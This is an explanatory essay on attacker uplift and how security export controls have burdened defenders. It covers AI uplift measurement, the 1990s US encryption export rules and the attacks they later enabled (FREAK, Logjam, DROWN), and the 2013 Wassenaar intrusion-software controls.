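# Attacker uplift and the cost of security controls to defenders: encryption, intrusion software, exploits and frontier AI

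## What is attacker uplift, and how can describing it shape a rule?

Attacker uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a tool than with the best alternative already available. Developers and governments use the term in evaluating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to judge whether a new model makes serious harm easier. The concern is older than the term. Tools that probe software for weaknesses and tools that hide data have always had both lawful and criminal users, and governments have more than once restricted them to hinder criminals or foreign spies. The United States restricted encryption in the last century. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their export rules, did the same with intrusion software in 2013, and in June 2026 a US directive cut off foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

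Security professionals have often objected that such rules hurt them more than the intended targets. One possible explanation is how the danger was first described. Describing a danger only as an attack tends to lead to a rule against attacks, and much of what defenders do would fit a written description of an attack.

### One exploit, two uses

A routine job shows the overlap. Suppose a hospital runs forty file servers, and the maker of the server software announces a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. The server copies the name of an uploaded file into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the name's length, so a very long name overwrites memory that controls what the server does next. The maker releases a patch, a small change to the code that adds the missing check. An engineer installs it on all forty machines and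 wants to confirm that it worked.

She writes a short program that sends an overlong file name. An unpatched server will run the extra characters as instructions and write a harmless line in its own log. Her program is an exploit, meaning code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. It is also a proof of concept, because it does only what is needed to show that the flaw is real. Before the patch, the line appears in every log. Afterwards, it still appears on three machines, which nobody had restarted. Without the exploit, the hospital would still have believed those three were safe.

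JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a defender's blog post from Johannes Kepler University Linz, calls a full proof of concept an optimal test case for checking whether a bug is still open. It adds two points that matter for rule-making. An exploit that reliably runs a command inside the program is a much better test than one that merely crashes it, so the version that looks more like a weapon is also more useful to the defender. And many people who build and harden systems lack the skill to write such exploits, so they depend on others to share them. If the exploit fails, the flaw may still be there, because some other protection or a chance change in the system could have blocked it. Bug reports often arrive without a proof of concept. In *PoCGen*, Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel (2025) describe proofs of concept as essential for fixing a vulnerability, testing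 the patch and making sure the flaw does not return, and they try to generate the missing ones automatically.

Somebody else could change one line of the engineer's program so that it copies patient records instead of writing to a log. Programs like this are usually called dual-use, meaning useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 people who develop proofs of concept and found that these range from simple crashes to finished weapons, with no clear dividing line. They also cite evidence of attackers exploiting a flaw within 22 minutes of its disclosure.

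### Measuring uplift

That a tool could help an attacker does not settle how much it would. For a given kind of attacker, attempting a given task in a given time, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the tool − chance of success with the best available alternative

Defender uplift is the same measure for people who find, fix, detect or recover from attacks.

Uplift can look large or small depending on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Suppose an inexperienced attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain kind of company network with existing tools and a 6% chance with a new one. The chance has tripled, but it has risen by only four percentage points, and the attacker still fails 94 times in 100. A headline writer would probably report the tripling and the tool's maker the four points, and both would be correct. If a skilled crew's chance goes from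 60% to 70%, the ratio is only 1.17, but over a thousand attempts the crew gains 100 extra break-ins while the novice gains 40. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that, with biological weapons, states and equally well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they start from a high base, but even a modest improvement in their capabilities could matter more in absolute terms. It recommends separate figures for separate groups of users.

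Many researchers nonetheless prefer the ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they measure it by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. A ratio has no units, so researchers can compare uplift on a task scored in minutes with uplift on one scored in percentages. If the unaided user has no chance of success, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat that as a sign of a wholly new capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses a ratio, dividing the average risk with AI by the average risk without it.

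The difference is more practical for someone drafting a rule, though, because multiplying it by the number of attempts and the average harm of a successful one gives the expected extra harm, so long as the tool changes neither of those quantities. Doing the same calculation with a tripling also requires the starting rate of 2%.

The difference can also be zero or negative. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer because some trials have found that people do no better with AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, two of the attack scenarios, one of espionage and one of ransomware, had a lower expected risk at current AI capabilities than at the baseline.

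Choosing the alternative to measure against is harder than the arithmetic. If the novice above would have a 0.5% chance with no tools, the same 6% is a twelvefold increase over that baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compare against open documents, search engines and ordinary software, which is sensible, but an attacker in 2026 may also have a rival company's AI model. The dispute over the June 2026 controls was partly about this choice. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) recount in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that Anthropic answered the finding behind the directive by saying that other public models could discover the same flaws, and that nobody had a shared way to say how much the contested technique added.

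Subtracting the attacker's gain from the defender's also doesn't show who comes out ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that finding vulnerabilities and producing patches are different kinds of performance, which need not share a scale. For example, a four-point rise in patches shipped on time does not cancel a four-point rise in successful break-ins.

### Framing

Framing is the choice of which user, task, baseline and consequence to put first when describing a capability. The hospital engineer's program is both "code that takes control of hospital servers" and "a test that found three unpatched servers". A legislator who had heard only the first description would want a different law from one who had heard only the second.

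Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but when it does, it means a change between one model version and the next.

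A whole document can also emphasise either attack or defence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) acknowledges a "dual-use dilemma" in its first sentence on the subject, then discusses the ability under the heading "Cyber Offense" and introduces automated defence later, as a mitigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead starts with defence, discussing AI as a means of resilience and warning that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors exploit them. Neither choice is a mistake. A report on risks has good reason to begin with attackers, and where a tool gives defenders little, a description that weights both uses equally would mislead more than one that emphasises attack.

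### How export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places or persons. Wassenaar's lists have no legal force until member states write them into national law. The American version is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2019) takes exporters through five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

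An exporter answers "What is it?" by checking the Commerce Control List, a long catalogue of technical descriptions. If an item matches an entry, the entry and the destination country determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Lawyers call this a list-based control, meaning that it applies to an item because of its technical description, whoever uses it. Dual-use items usually appear on this list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 730.3 “Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines them as items with civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

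An end-user control applies because of who will receive an item or what they will do with it, and it can cover items that appear on no control list. The best-known example is the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds persons to this list when it reasonably believes they are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests.

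Both kinds can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the hospital engineer's exploit were on the list, showing its source code to a colleague on a work visa could require a licence. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a guide from a company that sells security-testing tools, notes that taking a laptop abroad with controlled software on it is also an export.

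The export regulations allow a good deal of activity without a licence. The deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents or, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, to fundamental research of the sort that scientists ordinarily publish. The Bureau also reports that only a relatively small percentage of exports under the regulations require a licence application. The existence of a control is therefore a poor guide to the burden it imposes, which depends on what the entry describes and which exceptions remain.

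Security tools are hard to control either by listing them or by restricting who can receive them. A security engineer's exploit and a thief's may be almost identical, so no technical description will separate them. An end-user control could, but only where the supplier knows who the customer is, and criminals seldom order under their own names. The control also delays honest customers, such as a foreign hospital that fills in the form truthfully and has to wait.

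### From description to rule

Framing could turn into a burden on defenders by a path with four steps:

1. An official, a company or a campaigner describes a capability as an attack.
2. Drafters write the rule around that description, and it covers whatever matches, including the exploit that tests a patch.
3. Law-abiding users comply. They apply for licences, wait, strip features out of their products or give the tool up.
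4. Attackers go elsewhere, whether to a foreign supplier, a free copy or an older tool that does the job. Some just use the same tool without asking.

If all four steps hold, the rule lowers defender uplift and leaves attacker uplift roughly unchanged. But this is a hypothesis, and any of the steps could fail. Officials can hear an alarming description and still write in exemptions for defenders. Compliance may be cheap. The fourth step is probably the easiest to assume and the hardest to show, because an attacker who depends on a law-abiding supplier may have no obvious alternative. A rule that slows that attacker could be worth a fair amount of inconvenience to everyone else.

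The link between the first two steps needs the most care. List-based controls are broad because they ignore who the user is, and a drafter who had never heard the technology discussed in terms of attacks might write the same text by copying the form of earlier entries. The rule would then burden defenders, but the framing would not have caused that burden. A rule that spared defenders even though its backers talked only about attacks would count against the hypothesis, as would a rule that caught defenders even though its backers used neutral terms.

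The evidence for the first step has changed since the encryption rules and the Wassenaar controls, which did not rest on formal uplift evaluations. Those evaluations came with frontier AI. Paskov and colleagues describe the standard design, a randomised trial in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others without. They discussed 16 such studies with the people who ran them; six concerned biology, seven looked at misuse by an attacker, and the median study had 110 participants. Company policy encouraged the use of this method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve AI companies that published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and both EU and Californian law now refer to such documents. Work on computer attacks followed, including a RAND trial reported in *Investigating the potential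 use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

For encryption and intrusion software, "framing" therefore means how officials and campaigners described the danger in speeches, testimony and the notes that accompany a draft rule. These records can show what people feared and whom they had in mind, but they contain no measurements of uplift. Anyone who wants to know how large the threat was has to estimate it from what attackers could get elsewhere at the time.

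## What did encryption export rules cost the people they left with weak encryption?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It is a defensive tool, but it can protect an army's orders as well as a customer's card number, and governments were its main users until the 1970s. American law treated it as a weapon, and before 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department, which administers the US Munitions List, a catalogue of military goods.

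Because encryption was on that list, the State Department licensed its export. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compares the State Department's procedure with the Commerce Department's procedure for dual-use goods. State Department officials could take as long as they needed, refuse on very general grounds and disregard equivalent foreign products, and courts could not review their decisions. Commerce officials had 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse and had to consider what foreign companies sold. The State Department therefore had no duty to consider what a foreign buyer could get elsewhere, which is the baseline for any estimate of uplift.

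The rules existed mainly to protect signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, which in the United States is the job of the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to keep watch on the industry, since a company applying for a licence had to explain how its product worked. The police also had an interest, because encryption can defeat a court-authorised wiretap. No law restricted encryption inside the country, but the FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed its sale there too.

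Over time the State Department let weaker products through. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's list if it encrypted data with 40-bit keys and exchanged them using RSA keys of at most 512 bits. The drafters also accommodated some defenders. Banking products could use encryption of any strength, and products that only checked identities or detected tampering were exempt. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

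### What a longer key buys

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number. If the cipher has no flaw, the best an eavesdropper can do is try the keys one by one, and on average they will find the right one after trying half of them.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

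| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.3 × 10^25 years |

A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so an attacker has 65,536 (2^16) times as many possible keys to try. An attacker with more money can buy more machines, and a thousand of them could try every 56-bit key in under three years. No budget is large enough to do the same at 128 bits. Attackers also benefit as computers get faster. The committee assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months. At that rate, each extra bit protects a message for another 18 months against an attacker with a fixed budget, so the 16 bits between 40 and 56 added about 24 years of protection.

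The RSA limit needs a different calculation. RSA is a public-key method that lets a browser send a new secret key to a website it has never dealt with. The website publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can read what the browser sends. Factoring is far quicker than trying every possible key, so RSA numbers must be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection. The committee suggested about 1,024 bits of RSA to protect a 56-bit key. Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number, which has about 155 decimal digits, in 1999.

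### Who ended up with the weak versions

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA showed that a 40-bit key gave little protection by finding one in eight days. The key had encrypted an order form, with a made-up name and address, sent in "secure" mode to the online shop of the browser maker Netscape. The record of that exchange had been posted as a public challenge. Doligez searched for the key on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and he noted that many people had access to that much computing power.

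The export rules also left Americans with weak encryption, though only foreigners were supposed to have it. Americans could legally buy a boxed copy of Netscape's browser with 128-bit encryption, but downloading the browser was easier. Because people abroad could download it too, Netscape limited the download to encryption it was allowed to export. The committee found that the download was much more widely used in the United States than the boxed copy. Microsoft similarly shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

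Selling a single version with weak encryption at home and abroad often made commercial sense. Writing a second version of a program costs relatively little, but marketing and supporting it costs a lot more, and about half of the American industry's sales were abroad. The committee concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States, where the law allowed any strength.

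The rules also led people to remove security features that were exempt. Kerberos checks users' identities across a network, a use the rules were meant to leave alone, but it could also encrypt messages. To avoid the rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, apparently without knowing or trusting that some of them were exempt. A multinational told the committee that intruders had broken into a support office in China and copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, which made it hard to get a licence to send encryption there.

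In 1996 Lotus, whose Notes program handled email and shared documents for large companies, reached a compromise with the government. The international edition of Notes used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 bits of each key with an NSA public key and attached the result to the message. The NSA could decrypt those 24 bits and search the remaining 2^40 possibilities, while a thief had to search all 2^64. Compared with an ordinary export product, which used 40-bit keys, this made a foreign customer's messages about 17 million times harder for a thief to read and no harder for the NSA. Customers were better protected from criminals and business rivals, but foreign governments got no more protection from the United States.

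### What the government got in return

The rules kept foreign targets' communications readable to some extent, which a supporter could say justified these costs. The National Research Council's committee agreed with officials that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign firms built encryption into general-purpose software. Critics cited the 1,181 encryption products that the company Trusted Information Systems had counted worldwide by March 1996, but most of the encryption that people could download came as a separate program, which is less convenient than a feature of software they already have. The committee also read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted a one-character key,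 though it added that American products were not necessarily better.

Strong American encryption would have helped foreign targets more if their alternatives were poor. Major powers designed their own ciphers, so a better American browser would have given them almost nothing, and export rules could not stop them from encrypting. A small government or company with no cryptographers had much poorer alternatives and would have gained more from strong encryption built into its ordinary software. These were the targets whose communications the rules kept readable. The amount of intelligence this produced was secret. The committee also could not fully separate the effect of the rules from indifference to encryption, since few Americans encrypted anything either.

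The same reasoning explains two cases for which the government was widely ridiculed. From 1993, federal investigators pursued Philip Zimmermann, the author of a free email encryption program called PGP, after somebody else posted it on the internet. They closed the case in January 1996 without charges. In the second case, the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but not of a disk with the same code. The committee saw some logic in both. Two copies of PGP abroad would not have hurt the NSA, but 20 million might have. People make mistakes when they type in code from a book, and a policy of denial works by adding many such obstacles. The committee still thought that the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous" when taken to this extreme.

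### Lost sales

Industry groups complained most about lost sales, the cost with the weakest evidence. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. That year, the Business Software Alliance estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project calculated that by 2000 the rules could endanger $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of computer systems associated with encryption products. National security officials thought these figures were considerably overstated.

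The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because it was hard to decide what to count. Customers who choose a foreign supplier may want better encryption or just a lower price, and they seldom say which. It is also unclear whether the total should include the full price of a word processor that happens to encrypt files. The committee settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year. That figure covers the sales that the rules affected, so readers can infer little from it about how many of those sales companies lost.

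Individual cases are more convincing. An American bank wanted to send encryption to its own branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. One technology company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although government contacts had told it that approval would be a formality. These are still reports from interested parties, and the committee did not survey every affected firm. But some companies would speak only in confidence, because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next licence application.

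### Repeal

In 1996 the National Research Council's committee recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not eliminate them. The committee acknowledged that strong encryption protects terrorists from the police as well as businesses from spies, and that wider exports would probably make interception harder in the short term. Keeping some controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. But the committee expected encryption to spread whatever the government did, and it judged that the benefits outweighed the harm. Thirteen of its members had security clearances, and they decided that the classified details were not essential to the argument.

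Its main proposal was to make products with 56-bit DES easy to export if companies gave the government full technical details of them. DES, the Data Encryption Standard, was a cipher that the US government had published in the 1970s, and banks around the world relied on it. The committee thought DES would remain good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days.

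President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996, but exports remained restricted. His order exempted encryption from the department's usual duty to consider foreign supply, on the grounds that exports could cause harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority.

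Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had devised an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, post a program that used it and discuss both at open meetings. In February 1995 he sued the government, in the case usually known as *Bernstein v. United States*. He argued that requiring a licence to publish was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place, which the First Amendment rarely permits. Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case in April 1996 and held that source code counts as speech. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one, but then withdrew its decision to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first.

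The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source encryption code if they notified the government. Some controls remained, including those on exports to embargoed countries, but the restrictions on encryption strength ended for most people who made or used software.

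### How the weak keys came back

By then the export limits were built into TLS (earlier versions were called SSL), the protocol that browsers and websites use for secure connections. Each connection begins with a handshake. The browser lists the combinations of cryptographic methods it supports, the server picks one, and they agree on a secret from which both derive their keys. Each then sends the other a checksum of the handshake messages, protected by the new secret, to show that nobody has altered them.

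SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included deliberately weak "export" combinations of algorithms to comply with the American rules, and many servers went on supporting them for old browsers. This could expose users of modern browsers too, although it had seemed harmless because those browsers never asked for the weak combinations. Someone on the network who can force both sides into a weak exchange and break it in time can also forge the final checksum meant to reveal tampering with the handshake, because that checksum depends on the secret the handshake has just produced.

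FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA and other researchers announced in March 2015, did this to RSA:

1. The attacker connects to a server, asks for export-grade RSA and receives a temporary 512-bit key. Servers typically kept the same temporary key until they restarted.
2. The attacker factors it, which in 2015 took several hours on commodity hardware.
3. A victim's browser then asks the same server for ordinary RSA. The attacker, sitting between the two on the network, changes the request to export RSA and alters the reply to hide the change.
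4. The server sends its 512-bit key with a genuine signature. The browser never asked for a temporary key and should break off, but because of a bug it accepts.
5. The browser encrypts the secret with the weak key. The attacker decrypts it, forges the checksum, and can now read and change everything.

The bug affected Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome, among others. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that still accepted export RSA. On 3 March they found it on 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted and on 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections. The first figure later fell to 6.5% as operators disabled it. On 10 March the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still on the list of sites that accepted it.

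Two months later came Logjam, which needed no bug in the browser. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that the flaw was in TLS itself. Their target was Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides share a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder when *g^b* is divided by *p*. The browser does the same with its own secret *a*, and both can then calculate a shared secret from *g^ab*. An eavesdropper who wants it has to work backwards from the server's message to *b*, which is extremely hard if *p* is long enough. Export rules had limited *p* to 512 bits. The attack went as follows:

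1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the attacker changes this to the export version.
2. The server chooses a 512-bit prime and signs it together with its half of the exchange. The signature does not cover the name of the chosen method, so nothing in the signed message marks it as export-grade.
3. The attacker changes the server's reply to read "ordinary Diffie-Hellman" and passes the signed message on. The browser sees a valid signature and carries on with the short prime.
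4. The attacker works out *b*, derives the keys and forges the checksum.

The last step has to happen while the browser is waiting, but nearly all of the work depends only on the prime and can be done in advance. Of the popular sites that allowed export Diffie-Hellman, 92% used one of two primes. After about a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Some browsers gave up before then, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages. The attack worked against 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains, and against 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates.

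*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that exploits a still older protocol, SSLv2, from 1995. The victim's browser never uses weak encryption. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections in which browsers have encrypted their secrets with the server's full-strength, 2,048-bit RSA key. The attacker then modifies the recorded messages and submits them, over some 40,000 connections, to any machine that has the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2, such as a forgotten mail server. The machine decrypts each message and replies using an export-grade key with only 40 secret bits. By trying the possible values of those bits, the attacker finds out whether the modified message decrypted to something valid, and each success reveals a little more about one of the original secrets.

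The whole attack took about 2^50 steps of computation, as many as trying every 40-bit key 1,024 times. According to *DROWN*, rented Amazon computers did it in under eight hours for $440. In 1995 Doligez had needed eight days to try little more than half of the 40-bit keys once. This time browser makers could do nothing to protect their users, and only server operators could fix the problem.

| Attack | Weak component | Servers with trusted certificates | Popular sites | Source |
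|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA | 36.7% | 9.6% | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | 3.4% | 8.4% | Adrian and colleagues |
| DROWN | 40-bit keys in SSLv2 | 22% | 25% | *DROWN*; for popular sites, a talk by Nadia Heninger |

Heninger, who worked on both Logjam and DROWN, gave the last of these figures in *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. All the percentages count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not people who lost anything, and each attack required someone able to intercept the victim's traffic. The export rules certainly left servers exposed and in need of repair, but nobody has counted the victims.

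The Logjam scans give a rough estimate of how much of this was due to the export rules rather than to other weaknesses common in old software. Among the million most popular domains, Adrian and colleagues found 118 secure sites that used primes of 512 bits or less for ordinary connections, through carelessness or neglect. The number rose to 45,100 when they included sites that an attacker could force to use the export option. Almost all the exposure to 512-bit attacks on these sites therefore came from a feature that existed only because of the rules.

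But programmers and server operators, rather than the rules, kept that feature available for 15 years. FREAK also required a browser bug, and DROWN required operators to leave an obsolete protocol running and reuse their keys. The most common weak prime in the Logjam scans came from Apache, a widely used web server program, whose developers added it in 2005, five years after the government stopped requiring such weak encryption.

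## What did the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software catch?

Before Muammar Gadhafi lost power in Libya in 2011, European firms had supplied his government with systems for secretly monitoring the internet. WTTL (2013), a trade newsletter, reports that European members of the Wassenaar Arrangement first proposed new export controls after discovering this. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that human rights groups sued a French company over equipment that activists linked to the torture of Libyan dissidents. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups urged the government to restrict software that could intercept emails and webcam images. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the dual-use list, which the members adopted in December 2013. One covered equipment that monitors traffic across a network, and the other covered intrusion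 software. The intrusion software control caused most of the later dispute.

Supporters described the danger differently. Campaigners talked about dissidents under surveillance. Omanovic's *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (2013) reports that the British draft used the label "offensive cyber tools". The official reason, which Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* repeats, was that such tools could harm international and regional security and stability. The attacker supporters had in mind was usually a government that bought spyware to use on its critics, and SecurityWeek names FinFisher and Hacking Team as suppliers of the kind the controls were meant to hinder.

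Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials involved in drafting the controls never intended to catch legitimate research tools and had tried to exclude them. Privacy International found this believable, partly because Britain was spending £860 million over five years to promote its own cybersecurity industry.

### A definition and three entries

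Software had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques that stop a program from running code it shouldn't. One such technique is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Second, the software had to extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that it ran instructions from outside.

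A file server's standard path might be to read a file's name, save the file and send a reply. An exploit that makes the server run an outsider's instructions changes that path. The definition of intrusion software excluded debuggers and other tools for studying how programs work, copy-protection software, and software for tracking lost equipment.

Members did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might have broken the law, and antivirus companies would have needed licences to send each other samples. They controlled the things people use to make and run it:

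| Entry | What it controlled in 2013 |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed to do the same |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software |

A general note to the control lists exempted software in the public domain and mass-market products that anyone could buy from a shop or website and install without much help from the supplier. *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) quotes the note.

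### A spyware console, a testing tool and a bug report

Hacking Team's main product, RCS, was close to what the drafters meant to control. With this kind of product, a police officer uses a console to prepare a small program, gets it onto a suspect's phone and reads the messages it sends back. The program is intrusion software because it hides from antivirus software and extracts data. The console generates, delivers and commands the program, so it needed a licence under 4.D.4. The mass-market note did not exempt the console, because companies sell these systems to governments rather than over the counter.

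A penetration-testing tool does many of the same things with the permission of the server's owner. The tester picks a server, the tool generates an exploit and sends it, and the tester can then give the server commands. Consent was not part of the 2013 definition. Whether the tool needed a licence depended mostly on how its maker distributed it. Metasploit, a widely used testing framework, has a free version that anyone can download, and the public-domain note exempted that version from control. The note did not exempt an expensive product that came with a lot of technical support. Privacy International, which defended the controls, acknowledged that it did not know whether large makers of testing products would need licences.

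The third case is a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and wants to report it. She writes a proof of concept that gets past ASLR and opens the calculator program, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attacker could run any code. In *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien points out that any such program meets the definition of intrusion software. But the entries did not control intrusion software itself, so she could send the program without a licence.

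Her covering letter was more likely to be controlled. A good report explains how the exploit works and how to make it work every time, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software under 4.E.1.c. She might therefore need a licence to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw, although she wouldn't need one to publish it for everyone, including criminals.

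### The American proposal

The United States usually adopts Wassenaar changes within a few months, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware US Finally Enacts Intrusion Software Rule*, a law firm's guide. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security waited until 20 May 2015 and then published only a proposal, in the Federal Register, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It went further than the agreed text in several ways:

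- Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, with hardly any exceptions apart from exports for the US government.
- Mass-market software would lose its exemption.
- The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
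- Applicants would have to describe their product's functions in detail and hand over the relevant source code if the bureau asked for it.

In the proposal, the bureau settled the question Privacy International had left open by stating that the entries included penetration-testing products and that controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The bureau already regulated many of these products because they contained encryption, but most could be exported under a licence exception that would no longer apply. It expected to offset this by issuing broad licences to certain kinds of customer. It also promised to look favourably on exports to many American subsidiaries, to business partners in some allied countries and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

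The bureau admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would interfere with legitimate vulnerability research, although the law did not require it to ask.

### What companies and researchers objected to

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main complaints in almost 300 comments: that the entries covered more than intended, that licensing would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Some objections were about the American additions and others about the Wassenaar text itself.

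Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, thought the definition of intrusion software was too broad. Antivirus products often "hook" into other programs, briefly diverting them into the antivirus product's own code to check what they are doing. That changes the program's execution path. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) had made a similar argument in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*. They wrote, for example, that Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to patch and monitor running software, squarely fitted the definition.

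That probably overstates the problem. Software also had to be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat a protection, and nobody designed Detours for that. A prosecutor might argue otherwise, but the text supports some of their other examples more strongly.

One of those examples is the malware sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which analysts run malicious software to see what it does. Its makers design it specifically to operate and communicate with intrusion software, and entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 used those words to describe what they controlled. In a comment to the bureau, Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that FireEye's own product and most antivirus engines contain a sandbox. He also named tools that search programs for flaws by generating exploits automatically. Software makers want these tools because a working exploit proves that existing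 protections have not already dealt with the flaw. The bureau had written that the only defensive products it knew the rule would catch were those for penetration testing.

The bureau tried to reassure people by answering common questions. In the passages Bratus quotes, it confirmed that people would not need a licence to send someone an exploit or a proof of concept, or to explain what causes a vulnerability or how to find one. They would need one for technical data on making an exploit that "reliably and predictably" defeats protections. Bratus replied that vendors most need to hear about flaws that can be exploited this way, because they give low priority to flaws that existing protections already stop. He also could not see how the bureau could let people explain the cause of an unknown flaw while normally refusing licences for anything that supported zero-day exploits. The answers did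 not settle the matter even for informed readers such as Hinck, who in 2018 understood the bureau to have said that potentially any exploit sent abroad would need a licence.

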